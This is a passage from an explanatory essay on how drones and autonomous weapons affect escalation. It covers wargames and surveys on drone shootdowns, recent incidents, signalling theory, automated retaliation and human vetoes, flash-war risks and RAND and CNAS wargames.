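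Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, Dakastan, an American ally, has a territorial dispute with neighbouring Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

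None of the four teams that lost a Predator proposed a retaliatory strike, while all three that lost the Liberty did.

All four drone teams responded to the attack. One moved its flights further from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn Katunia publicly. Another proposed condemnation at the United Nations, threatened sanctions, planned fighter escorts for later drone flights and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. A third combined a diplomatic protest with a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth planned a show of force near the disputed region. Two teams left the wreckage where it was and one asked for its return. The remaining team would have tried to recover or destroy it, but only if that was easy.

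Two of the three teams that lost the Liberty chose to attack Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of the three sent troops into Katunia to bring the bodies back, even though this was dangerous and broke international law. The teams still tried to limit the fighting. One chose to destroy a single missile site with an aircraft that would stay on the friendly side of the border. Another picked hangars as targets to reduce the risk of killing anyone.

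Lin-Greenberg attributes the difference to both calculation and emotion. Members of the drone teams joked about their loss, and one group agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." After the aircrew died, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." All three teams that lost the Liberty wanted to weaken Katunia's ability to attack again, while none of the drone teams did.

Concern about reputation was common in both groups, which Lin-Greenberg had not expected. Three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would make the United States look irresolute, as did two of the three teams that had lost people. Some players feared that Katunia would shoot at a crewed aircraft next if it got away with destroying a drone. Their restraint depended on having other ways to respond, and might have ended after a second shootdown. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring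 harsher retaliation, especially from a state with few drones to spare.

Seven games are too few for the usual statistical analysis, but luck is unlikely to explain such a clean split. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever aircraft they lost, a random draw would place exactly those three in the crewed scenario only once in 35 times. The more serious doubt is how closely the game resembles a real crisis. The teams faced a written scenario, so no opponent reacted to their plans. They were also advising a commander, whereas an elected leader would have had to consider public opinion and live with the consequences.

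### The crew and the deaths

The aircraft shot down in the wargame was a drone in one version and carried a crew, who died, in the other. To separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of the aircraft being crewed, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar shootdown. Some read about a drone, and others read about a crewed aircraft whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. They chose among five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, the officers chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

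In his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) reported the same experiment with 1,609 members of the American public. He also varied whether the rival was militarily weak or strong. The table combines the two versions and scores responses from 1 (no action) to 5 (an airstrike).

| What the rival shot down | Average response | Chose no action | Chose an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|
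| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 3.49 | 3% | 27% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 3.44 | 3% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 3.22 | 4% | 16% |
| Drone | 2.57 | 15% | 8% |

Most of the difference in the average response remains when nobody dies. The gap between shooting down a drone and shooting down a crewed aircraft is 0.92 points if the pilot is killed and 0.65 if the pilot is rescued. Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and that people may attribute the pilot's survival to luck. Deaths matter more for airstrike support, which was 8% for a drone, 16% for a rescued pilot and 27% for a killed pilot. Even after a pilot's death, most respondents did not want an airstrike, whereas all three wargame teams that lost a crew planned an attack.

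The officers' explanations are weaker grounds for expecting restraint than their average response. The dissertation describes the reasons given by an earlier group of 77 officers, 19 of whom read about a drone being shot down. None of the 19 dismissed the shootdown as low-stakes, although 37% of the public did. Eight said the United States needed to show resolve or protect its interests, the same number as in the group that read about a rescued pilot. One lieutenant colonel wrote that whether the aircraft had a pilot "should be immaterial to the policy response".

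For *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran a separate experiment in 2016 that tested how people would respond if a rival shot down one of their country's aircraft over disputed territory. Of 259 Americans recruited online, 64% said they would shoot down the rival's next military aircraft if the one they lost was crewed, but only 23% if it was a drone. A group of 656 people with more expertise gave similar answers. Across the whole study, respondents who had served in the military were more likely than others to favour escalation after losing a drone.

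In India, by contrast, the type of aircraft made no statistically significant difference among 263 respondents, and support for escalating after a drone's loss was much higher than in the United States. CNAS suggests that decades of clashes with Pakistan over Kashmir may have made Indians more used to retaliation. If so, restraint over lost drones may be weakest in long-running territorial disputes, where it would be most useful. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) also questions whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond as Americans do, and adds that China's Communist Party could use official newspapers to stir up nationalist feeling before an aggressive response.

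### Shootdowns from 2015 to 2026

Two Turkish shootdowns in 2015 come close to a natural experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacked a Turkish supply convoy and sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean. It also imposed sanctions and moved to stop Russians from holidaying in Turkey.

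The contrast fits the wargames, but the two incidents differed in more than whether a pilot was aboard. The jet was the second aircraft Turkey had shot down within weeks, which may have hardened Russia's response. Russia could also deny owning the drone, because there was no pilot to be captured or killed. Denial lets a government avoid public demands for revenge, but only while the shootdown can plausibly stay obscure.

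In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Navy drone, and the loss was public. The drone cost $130 million, against just over $4 million for a Predator, but President Trump emphasised that "we had nobody in the drone" and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead of bombs. This case supports the claim that a lost machine creates less pressure for violence, even when the machine is expensive and everyone knows who destroyed it, though a state may still retaliate by a quieter method.

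More recent events in Europe also fit the pattern. According to MIT News, Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory during 2025, and member states typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire. Russia did not widen the conflict in response to losing drones, but defenders were more willing to fire when they knew nobody was aboard.

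In 2026, the United States did use bombs after losing a drone. At the end of May, Iran shot down an American MQ-1 Predator, the same type of drone that the wargame teams had refused to fight over. The Associated Press's *US bombs Iranian military sites and Kuwait is hit by drone and missile fire* (2026) reports that American aircraft then bombed radar and drone-control sites in Iran. Iran announced a retaliatory attack, and Kuwait's air defences fired on incoming drones and missiles that were apparently part of it.

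The shootdown may not have been the only cause of the American strikes. The military's statement, reported in *US says it conducted 'self-defense strikes' on Iranian drone command sites* (Guldogan, 2026), referred to "aggressive Iranian actions that included the shootdown" and described two of the targets, both attack drones, as threats to passing ships. The two countries had also been at war since February and were observing a fragile ceasefire, whereas Lin-Greenberg's theory concerns crises that have not yet become wars. Still, an Iranian commander who had concluded from what happened in 2019 that Washington does not bomb over a lost drone would have been wrong. Rivals who come to expect restraint may shoot down more drones, which is dangerous if the other side then retaliates.

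The American targets included a ground control station, a site where people operate drones. If a strike on such a site kills the supervisors, their leader has much more reason to retaliate than if it destroyed only equipment.

### When the machine does the killing

The wargames and surveys asked Americans how they would respond to losing an aircraft. In the border example, a drone killed five of the neighbour's citizens, and the neighbour lost no aircraft. Restraint over lost machines might explain why the patrolling state would accept the loss of two drones, but it gives the neighbour no reason to overlook the deaths.

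*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) extends his argument to drone attacks, which it argues offend a state's honour less than comparable attacks by crewed aircraft and so are less likely to provoke an aggressive response. Even if this is right, a drone attack can still provoke retaliation. In June 2026 the United States struck targets in Iran in response to a drone attack on a commercial ship, according to Scripps News' *US strikes Iranian targets after drone attack on a commercial vessel* (2026). Israel attacked T-4 in 2018 after a drone had merely entered its airspace. In both cases, the drone's low cost to its owner did not prevent retaliation.

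The wargames also did not test autonomous weapons. The Predator in the scenario was remotely piloted and unarmed, and it was flying in the airspace of a country that had invited the Americans. Losing an autonomous drone would probably produce a similar response, since neither kind has anyone aboard. The results are harder to extend to an armed drone that has chosen its own target and killed someone. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy is one of the questions still unanswered.

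### More incidents, each less likely to spread

*The Remote Revolution* combines the wargames and surveys with studies of American and Israeli drone operations. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make confrontations more frequent but less likely to escalate. Drones make force easier to use, but they can gather intelligence that helps leaders avoid a dangerous mistake, and losing one creates less pressure to retaliate. MIT News reports that he describes his predictions from these trends in the book as "probabilistic rather than deterministic", so some drone incidents could still lead to wider wars.

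Confrontations increase partly because people are more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. In the CNAS survey, 72% of the American public sample would support shooting down a rival's drone over disputed territory, compared with 45% for a crewed aircraft. One survey in *The Remote Revolution* found a larger difference. According to Amer Alnajar's review of the book, officers were five times as likely to shoot down an Iranian Shahed 129 drone as an equally threatening crewed Su-25 jet.

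Alnajar's main criticism is that Lin-Greenberg never combines the higher frequency of incidents with the lower chance that each one escalates to reach a conclusion about overall violence. The evidence is about single incidents, but Lin-Greenberg gives policy advice as if the effect of drones on whole conflicts were known. Alnajar also notes that Lin-Greenberg concedes in the book that drones shrink the range of settlements that both rivals would prefer to fighting. In the earlier bargaining example, reducing one side's losses from war also shrank this range, by raising the lowest share of territory that side would accept from 50% to 58%.

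The two effects have to be multiplied. The expected number of wider wars is the number of incidents times the chance that each one leads to a wider war. With invented figures:

| Incidents | Chance that each leads to a wider war | Expected wider wars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with crewed aircraft | 10% | 1.0 |
| 40 with uncrewed aircraft | 2% | 0.8 |
| 60 with uncrewed aircraft | 2% | 1.2 |

In this example, uncrewed aircraft make each incident one-fifth as likely to spread. They reduce the expected number of wars only if there are fewer than five times as many incidents, which here means fewer than 50. Nobody has measured either rate. The wargames suggest that losing an uncrewed aircraft is less likely to lead to escalation than losing a crewed one, but they don't show how much less likely, and they can't show how many additional incidents uncrewed aircraft cause.

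The table also assumes that uncrewed aircraft replace crewed ones. If a government adds drones but keeps flying its crewed missions, the ten original incidents still happen, and with 40 drone incidents they produce 1.8 expected wars. That is more than before, even though each drone incident is much safer. CSIS found that American reconnaissance followed roughly this pattern. Total flight hours in 2016 were about nine times those of 2002, while crewed hours stayed roughly constant. Much of that growth served campaigns against terrorist groups, so it doesn't show how often drones add to confrontations between states. But Lin-Greenberg's argument for restraint is about drones that replace crewed aircraft, which may not be true of most drones.

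An average of 2% can also hide large differences between incidents. Suppose that 50 of the 60 drone incidents kill nobody and have a 1% chance of leading to a wider war, while the other ten kill people and have a 7% chance. The first group adds 0.5 expected wars and the second adds 0.7, for the same total of 1.2. If human supervisors prevented five of the deadly attacks, the total would fall to 0.85, below the starting figure of 1.0. They would do so only if those five attacks were mistakes. If commanders wanted all ten, the supervisors would let them go ahead and the total would stay at 1.2.

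## Whether threats made with expendable weapons are believed

A state can sometimes avoid a war by threatening one. In the border example, the first state may have sent its drones mainly to warn the neighbour that it will fight for the hills. If the neighbour believes the warning, it stays on its own side and the drones have nothing to attack, but if it doesn't believe the warning, it may seize a hilltop and end up in a war neither government wanted.

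The neighbour needs to know the other state's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight over this particular dispute. As in the earlier bargaining example, that state's words alone are weak evidence, because it has reason to overstate its resolve. On the standard view, a government shows resolve by accepting a loss or risk that it would not accept if it were bluffing.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

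In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends money it can't recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes backing down later more damaging to itself. A president who publicly promises to defend an ally spends nothing at the time, but voters may punish a retreat. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost.

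Some signals both sink costs and tie the sender's hands. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, recalls that the United States kept thousands of troops in Germany during the Cold War, although it did not expect them to win a ground war against the Soviet Union. They were a tripwire, because a Soviet invasion would have killed Americans and drawn their country into the war. Maintaining the troops was a sunk cost, and the prospect of their deaths tied the president's hands.

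The advantage of tying hands is that the state loses nothing if the threat works. But Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* that if the rival attacks anyway, a government that would otherwise have conceded may have to fight. They add that there is only thin evidence that audience costs are usually large enough to have this effect.

### A patrol with nobody aboard

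Four drones guarding a state's border hills make a poor tripwire, because a neighbour can shoot them down without killing anyone, and Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that it could expect a mild response. The neighbour may conclude that the state doesn't care much about the hills, and push further than it would have against a crewed patrol. That conclusion could be wrong, since the state might have sent drones because they are good at watching a border, and be ready to send infantry if they fail. Having a human supervise the drones makes no difference to this signal unless the supervisor is also in danger, for example by working within range of the neighbour's guns rather than on another continent.

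Some of Lin-Greenberg's players seem to have had a similar concern. Military Times describes a second scenario, which he left out of his paper, in which a rogue state had launched an intercontinental missile. The players had to plan a show of force with either a B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft. They sometimes chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both, the bomber to signal resolve and the uncrewed aircraft to signal capability. Military Times doesn't report how many teams made each choice. The players were sending the signal, so their choices show what they expected a rival to believe, which may differ from what a rival would believe.

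### When a cheap signal is enough

*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) argues that a low-cost signal can still be convincing if the war it threatens would also be low-cost. In the paper's model, a state is willing to fight if *pv* > *c*, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is how much it values the thing in dispute, and *c* is its cost of war. The model builds on Fearon's result that as the cost of war falls, so does the cost of the signal a resolved state needs to send.

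1. A bluffer is a state for which *pv* is less than *c*. It therefore values the prize at less than *c*/*p*.
2. Suppose the rival hands over the prize whenever it believes the threat. A successful bluff then gains the bluffer *v*, minus the cost of the signal.
3. A signal costing *c*/*p* is too expensive for any bluffer. It is still worth sending for a state that is willing to fight, because that state values the prize at more than *c*/*p*.
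4. If *c* falls, *c*/*p* falls with it.

The table uses invented figures and a 50% chance of winning.

| Situation | Cost of war (*c*) | Signal needed (*c*/*p*) | Cost of deployment | Does it rule out a bluff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry, either rival | 3 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Drones, weak rival | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Drones, strong rival | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2 | No |

Drones barely reduce the harm the sender would suffer in a war with the strong rival, because most of that harm would come from missiles hitting the sender's cities. Deploying drones shows that the sender values the hills at 2 or more, but it would fight only if it valued them at more than 5.6.

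Sterbenz and Trager likewise expect signals that involve little sacrifice to work against weak targets but not between equals. Between nuclear powers, they think mobilising drones would be far too small a sacrifice to show a willingness to suffer nuclear attack. The preference for a crewed bomber fits this prediction, since the rogue state in that scenario had an intercontinental missile. As machines take over more of the fighting, risking soldiers' lives may become an even stronger signal.

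The model assumes that the weak state can't do much harm outside the battlefield, but it could do so through terrorism or attacks on shipping. Sterbenz and Trager don't test their predictions. To show how much less war now endangers a state's own forces, they cite 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 in which no pilot died, but those drones were remotely piloted rather than autonomous.

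Even if cheaper weapons make threats more credible, they may not make war less likely. Sterbenz and Trager, like Gartzke, expect powerful states to take up minor disputes that they used to leave alone. They also expect these states' private diplomacy to become less convincing. A demand is convincing partly because the state making it risks something if talks fail, and a state sure of winning risks little. Such a state may instead rely on a reputation for carrying out its threats. Both sides then have an extra reason to fight, since backing down would make them look weak in the next dispute.

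### The threat to keep going

Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, goes further and argues that drones can make a threat more believable than ground troops can. Sending troops shows a willingness to start a war, but the enemy may expect to hold out until a public tired of casualties demands that they come home. A government that fights with drones loses no aircrew and spends less. In 2014, Zegart put the price of a Reaper drone at about $12 million, a tenth of that of a crewed F-22, and the annual cost of one service member in Afghanistan at $2.1 million. Voters therefore have less reason to end a drone campaign, so the enemy has less hope of outlasting it and more reason to believe the threat.

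Autonomy could extend this advantage. Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015) quotes Zegart as suggesting that AI and autonomous refuelling could let drones keep other drones flying for as long as it takes to win.

Zegart's evidence comes from a survey of 259 foreign military officers studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she concluded that high-cost threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed. Foreign officers are better placed than American wargame players to judge how such threats look from abroad, but they were answering a questionnaire rather than facing an attack. Zegart limits her claim to states with armed drones confronting states without them. She was thinking of a coming generation of drones that would be more like uncrewed fighter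 jets, and she expected their targets to develop countermeasures.

Research on counterterrorism suggests otherwise. Grieco and Hutto, quoted in Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), found that drones do heavy damage to terrorist groups but are poor tools for coercing them. Constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make it harder to send a clear threat and to assure the target of restraint if it complies. This is a problem for Zegart's argument, because a campaign that can continue indefinitely gives the target little reason to believe it will stop. Governments may respond differently from terrorist groups, though, so the finding doesn't refute her claim about states.

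Zegart's argument and the preference for a crewed bomber are compatible if they concern different doubts. Risking a crew helps convince a rival that a government will start fighting, while having plenty of machines helps convince it that the government will keep fighting for long. This may be why so many teams wanted to send both bombers.

### Letting a machine retaliate

A rival may also disbelieve a threat because carrying it out would be ruinous for both sides. If one nuclear power threatens another over a border, the second may reason that no leader would invite nuclear retaliation for a small piece of land. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that a leader can make the threat more credible by giving a computer the power to launch, because the computer will follow its instructions whatever the consequences. This is an extreme way of tying hands, because a leader who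 faces only audience costs can accept them and back down, which is impossible once nobody can stop the machine.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear launch system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision.

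Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether full automation would make a threat more credible. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, President Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, a computer would launch as soon as it detected NATO's attack.

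In a 2023 survey of 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by about 13. With automation, 20% strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9% without it. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might allow a human override. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to defy it. This is consistent with the idea that a possible override weakens a threat, although the surveys weren't designed to test that.

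The researchers then surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament, using the second survey's wording. The MPs put the chance of a nuclear launch at about 39% in both versions, and their estimates of the risk of accidents did not differ significantly. But their support for defying the threat was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

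For the MPs, stating the nuclear threat explicitly mattered more than automating it. Compared with a vague warning, an explicit threat under Putin's control increased their opposition to defying Russia by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added another 0.18 points. A government could therefore get much of the effect of an automated threat while leaving a human in charge.

Participants in all three surveys read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. A real rival may have no such confirmation, and a government could claim to have given up its veto while keeping a hidden off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, but they warn that other states may find it tempting. They wrote about this danger again in August 2026 in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

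### What a human veto costs

The border patrol could become a conventional version of the same threat if its drones attacked anyone who crossed the line and no operator could stop them. If an operator had fifteen seconds to cancel the attack, the neighbour would have a reason to test the line, because the operator might cancel rather than start a war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene, which encourages states to delegate them to machines.

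But a veto can also prevent a war over a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a computer error and did not pass it on.

To compare the two effects with invented numbers, suppose that without a veto the neighbour attacks in 2% of crises, and every attack leads to war. With a veto, the neighbour attacks in 5% of crises and the first state fights back four-fifths of the time, so real attacks lead to war in 4% of crises. Suppose also that every false alarm leads to war unless a supervisor stops it, which happens two-thirds of the time.

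| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of war without a veto | Chance of war with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | about 4.3% |
| 3% | 5% | 5% |
| 6% | 8% | 6% |

The veto makes war less likely only if the chance of a false alarm is above 3%. It also creates a 1% chance that the neighbour takes the hills unopposed. If the supervisor caught only one-third of false alarms, the chance of a false alarm would have to exceed 6% before the veto reduced the risk of war. Under purely nominal control, the supervisor would catch none. A neighbour that knew this would find the threat as credible as a fully automatic one. But if it took the veto seriously, it would be more likely to attack, and the state would still have no protection from false alarms.

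A government could try to reduce this drawback by letting the supervisor cancel only if no attack has taken place. This rule would be hard to enforce, since a supervisor able to cancel a response to a false alarm could also cancel a justified one out of fear.

Sawada and colleagues propose automating the signal and leaving the decision to fight with people. Before a state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it would adopt a law or an algorithm that matches each level of resolve to a visible, costly action. A state with little resolve then can't bluff by choosing the signal assigned to a more resolved one, so even a low-cost signal is informative. In their model, this makes war less likely than relying on audience costs that are too small to prevent bluffing.

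DEFCON, the American system of military alert levels, may be a partial precedent for using a law or algorithm to signal leaders' resolve. During the Cuban missile crisis, maintaining the alert level used up large amounts of spare parts, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would immediately notice if it were lowered. However, officials were discussing whether to lower it, which shows that they were free to change the signal. For a law or algorithm to be believed, a rival would have to trust that leaders couldn't rewrite it during a crisis and that it measured their resolve accurately.

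A state facing a weak rival gains little by giving up its veto over retaliation, because its threat is already believable if it would lose little in a war. Automatic retaliation would add more credibility against an equal, but a false alarm would also do far more damage. The state can instead keep the veto and show resolve by stating its threat explicitly or putting some of its own people at risk. Both methods can make it harder to back down, but they leave someone able to stop a mistaken attack.

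If both states give up their vetoes, each may hurry to commit first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls this a "commitment race" and warns that the commitments may be incompatible. In the border example, both states could program their drones to attack any armed vehicle in the disputed strip. The first patrol to enter would then start a fight that neither leader could call off.

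## Fast exchanges and mistaken attacks

Leaders can lose their veto without deciding to give it up. If two sides' weapons respond to each other within a second or two, a supervisor with full authority to stop them may not learn of the fight until it is nearly over.

### Twenty seconds on the border

Suppose that after the strike on the truck, the neighbour moves two air-defence batteries up to the line. The batteries can fire by themselves, and an officer in a bunker supervises them. The first state's commanders fear losing their drones, because a missile could arrive before the fifteen-second countdown ended. They therefore let a drone skip the countdown and fire at once on any radar that locks onto it. The timings below are invented.

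| Second | What the weapons do | What the drone operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wind pushes a drone towards the line, and the first battery's radar locks onto it | Nothing, because the screen shows no alert |
| 1 | The drone's software classifies the lock as an attack and launches a missile at the radar | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The battery detects the launch and fires at the drone | Notice an alert |
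| 4 | The other three drones, which share data with the first, fire at the second battery, which fires back | Read the alert |
| 6 | The first battery's missile destroys the first drone | See that a drone is gone |
| 8 | The first drone's missile hits the battery and kills three of its crew | Understand that the drones are attacking |
| 10 | The remaining drones receive the order to stop | Press the stop button |
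| 12 | Missiles already in the air destroy the second battery and two more drones | Watch |
| 20 | Nothing is left to shoot at | Telephone the commander |

The operator can first notice the exchange at second 2, understand it at second 8 and stop the drones at second 10. By then three people have died. A faster operator could not have saved them, because the missile that killed them left the drone before the alert appeared. Even at second 8, the operator knows only that the drones are attacking, and would have to replay the recordings to find out that a gust of wind started the exchange.

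The stop button also controls only one side's weapons. If the operator had pressed it at second 5, the second battery could have kept shooting at drones that no longer fired back. An operator who expects this has a reason to let the fight continue.

Neither side's software malfunctioned. The drone followed a rule about radar locks, and the battery followed a rule about incoming missiles. Each rule looks defensible by itself. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, doubts that experience will make such interactions predictable. Rivals keep replacing their systems, so lessons from a clash between two old systems may not apply to new ones. A military also can't solve the problem by making its own weapons fully predictable, since a more adaptable enemy system could exploit that predictability.

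Greater distances would give supervisors more time. A missile fired from 200 kilometres away takes minutes to arrive, and people on both sides could use those minutes to talk. But this helps only if the weapons under attack do not fire back until the missile lands, rather than as soon as they detect the launch.

### The flash crash and its circuit breaker

Writers on this danger often compare it to a stock-market crash. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss that afternoon. American regulators traced the fall to a very large automated sell order in an already volatile market. Fast trading programs then bought and sold the same contracts among themselves. Leys compares rival weapons to trading programs that drive each other into a loop of selling, too fast for people to notice until it is over. A similar loop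 between weapons would be a "flash war". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that analysts expect this to be one of the new risks from military AI.

The comparison fails because of how the crash ended. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause applied to every trader in that contract at once, so nobody lost by being the first to stop. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two rival armies have no authority above them that can halt both sides' weapons, and nobody can undo three deaths. Hotlines and agreements about incidents are the nearest substitutes, but they need people on both sides to respond, which takes longer than twenty seconds.

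In another way, the comparison exaggerates the danger, because trading programs can run as long as the market is open, while four drones soon run out of missiles. The border fight then ends unless something draws in larger forces, such as a network that orders every battery along the frontier to fire or a commander who sends more drones.

### Reasons to strike first or loosen supervision

Speed can also change what leaders and commanders do before fighting begins. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer (2017) and Michael Horowitz (2019) discussed the pressure on a state to strike first, or to supervise its own weapons less closely, when its rival has faster weapons.

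The pressure to strike first is clearest at sea, according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). Between navies with similar technology and training, the larger almost always wins. But a smaller navy that launches a surprise missile salvo may become the larger one within minutes. If eight ships surprise ten and sink four, they outnumber the remaining six. Missiles created this incentive long before AI, but CNAS expects crises to develop even faster as machines speed up decisions, either by making them or by advising the people who do.

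A leader who suspects that a rival is about to attack has to weigh the loss from striking first against the expected loss from waiting. Suppose the leader rates the loss from war at 4 if their own side strikes first and 10 if the rival does, with peace at 0. Striking first is then better if the rival is more than 40% likely to attack. If faster weapons raise the loss from being struck first to 16, the threshold falls to 25%. The rival can make the same calculation, and each side's fear of being attacked gives the other more reason to strike first.

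Requiring human approval can increase the loss from being struck first, because an enemy may destroy weapons before anyone approves their use. This is why a US Navy crew can set the Phalanx, a gun that defends a ship against missiles at close range, to fire automatically. Suppose letting weapons return fire automatically cuts the loss from 16 to 8. The leader is then better off waiting unless the chance of attack is above 50%.

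Looser supervision can therefore reduce the pressure to strike first, and a commander could sincerely defend it as a way to keep the peace. But it also raises the risk of exchanges like the one on the border, which began with an exception to the countdown. Competition may also leave less time to find dangerous rules in advance. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) warn that races push developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately.

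### Slow decisions after fast fights

Fast combat does not have to rush the decision to go to war. After the twenty seconds on the border, both leaders still have hours or days to find out what happened, and neither has to send troops. RAND research for the US Air Force supports this view, finding that individual technologies typically contribute to failures of deterrence but are not the main cause. *Wars Are Not Accidents* and CNAS both find few major wars that began by accident. Many historians think Germany wanted even the First World War, which many people consider an accident.

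In the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, a false alarm influenced a slower political decision. Bad weather and false radar returns led Americans to believe that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking their ships, but the attack seems never to have happened. Congress authorised the use of force three days later. According to CNAS, the Defense Secretary appears to have lied to Congress and the public because he wanted deeper American involvement. Officials had far more time to check the reports than the drone operator would have, but extra time does little to correct a mistake when leaders prefer the false account.

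The reply also works better for small clashes than for large ones. A state can lose four drones without changing who would win a war. But if a fast exchange destroys the radars and missiles that protect its fleet, its leaders may fear losing the fleet in the next exchange and feel they have hours rather than days to decide. RAND likewise found the risk greatest when several technologies together worsen the familiar causes of deterrence failure.

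Leaders also need to be able to stop their weapons once they decide on peace. Leys imagines a conflict in which the United States sends autonomous submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. Each side then destroys many of the other's communications satellites. Two weeks later, the United Nations brokers a ceasefire, but one submersible can't receive the news and sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they can't recall the others, and China breaks off the talks. The weapons' speed hardly matters in this scenario, because their supervisors couldn't regain control even in two weeks.

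### Wargames with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a RAND wargame in which China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

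In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. Her team had wondered beforehand whether machines might destroy each other without anyone caring. But the fighting escalated until people died, and after the first deaths, she says, "it was a different game". This fits the restraint over lost machines in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, but suggests that such restraint may be temporary if the machines keep fighting.

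To signal resolve and commitment, players also changed how autonomously their systems operated. Outside a game, a rival might not receive that signal, since according to CNAS it can't readily verify whether a system is autonomous or remotely controlled. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. It also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment to defend them.

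RAND calls its report exploratory. A single game can show one way escalation could happen, but not how likely it is or whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships and aircraft. Other research has not answered these questions. The Forge, an Australian defence website, notes that the American research organisation CNA also expects automated systems to be escalatory in a more recent report, but gives no empirical cases to support this.

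CNAS developed a later exercise with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the players faced a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. The United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and the United States and China both had large forces of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft. The exercise tested rules for encounters between such craft. CNAS concluded that governments might set these rules aside in a serious crisis, partly because uncrewed craft could serve as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to respond with less at stake. Such a response would be stabilising as long as the rival saw it the same way.

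*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment centred on a mistaken attack. The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team played officials advising the American president on a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where an American carrier group faced many small boats of China's maritime militia.

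1. The teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied at random whether the weapon was highly accurate and whether its crew was well trained.
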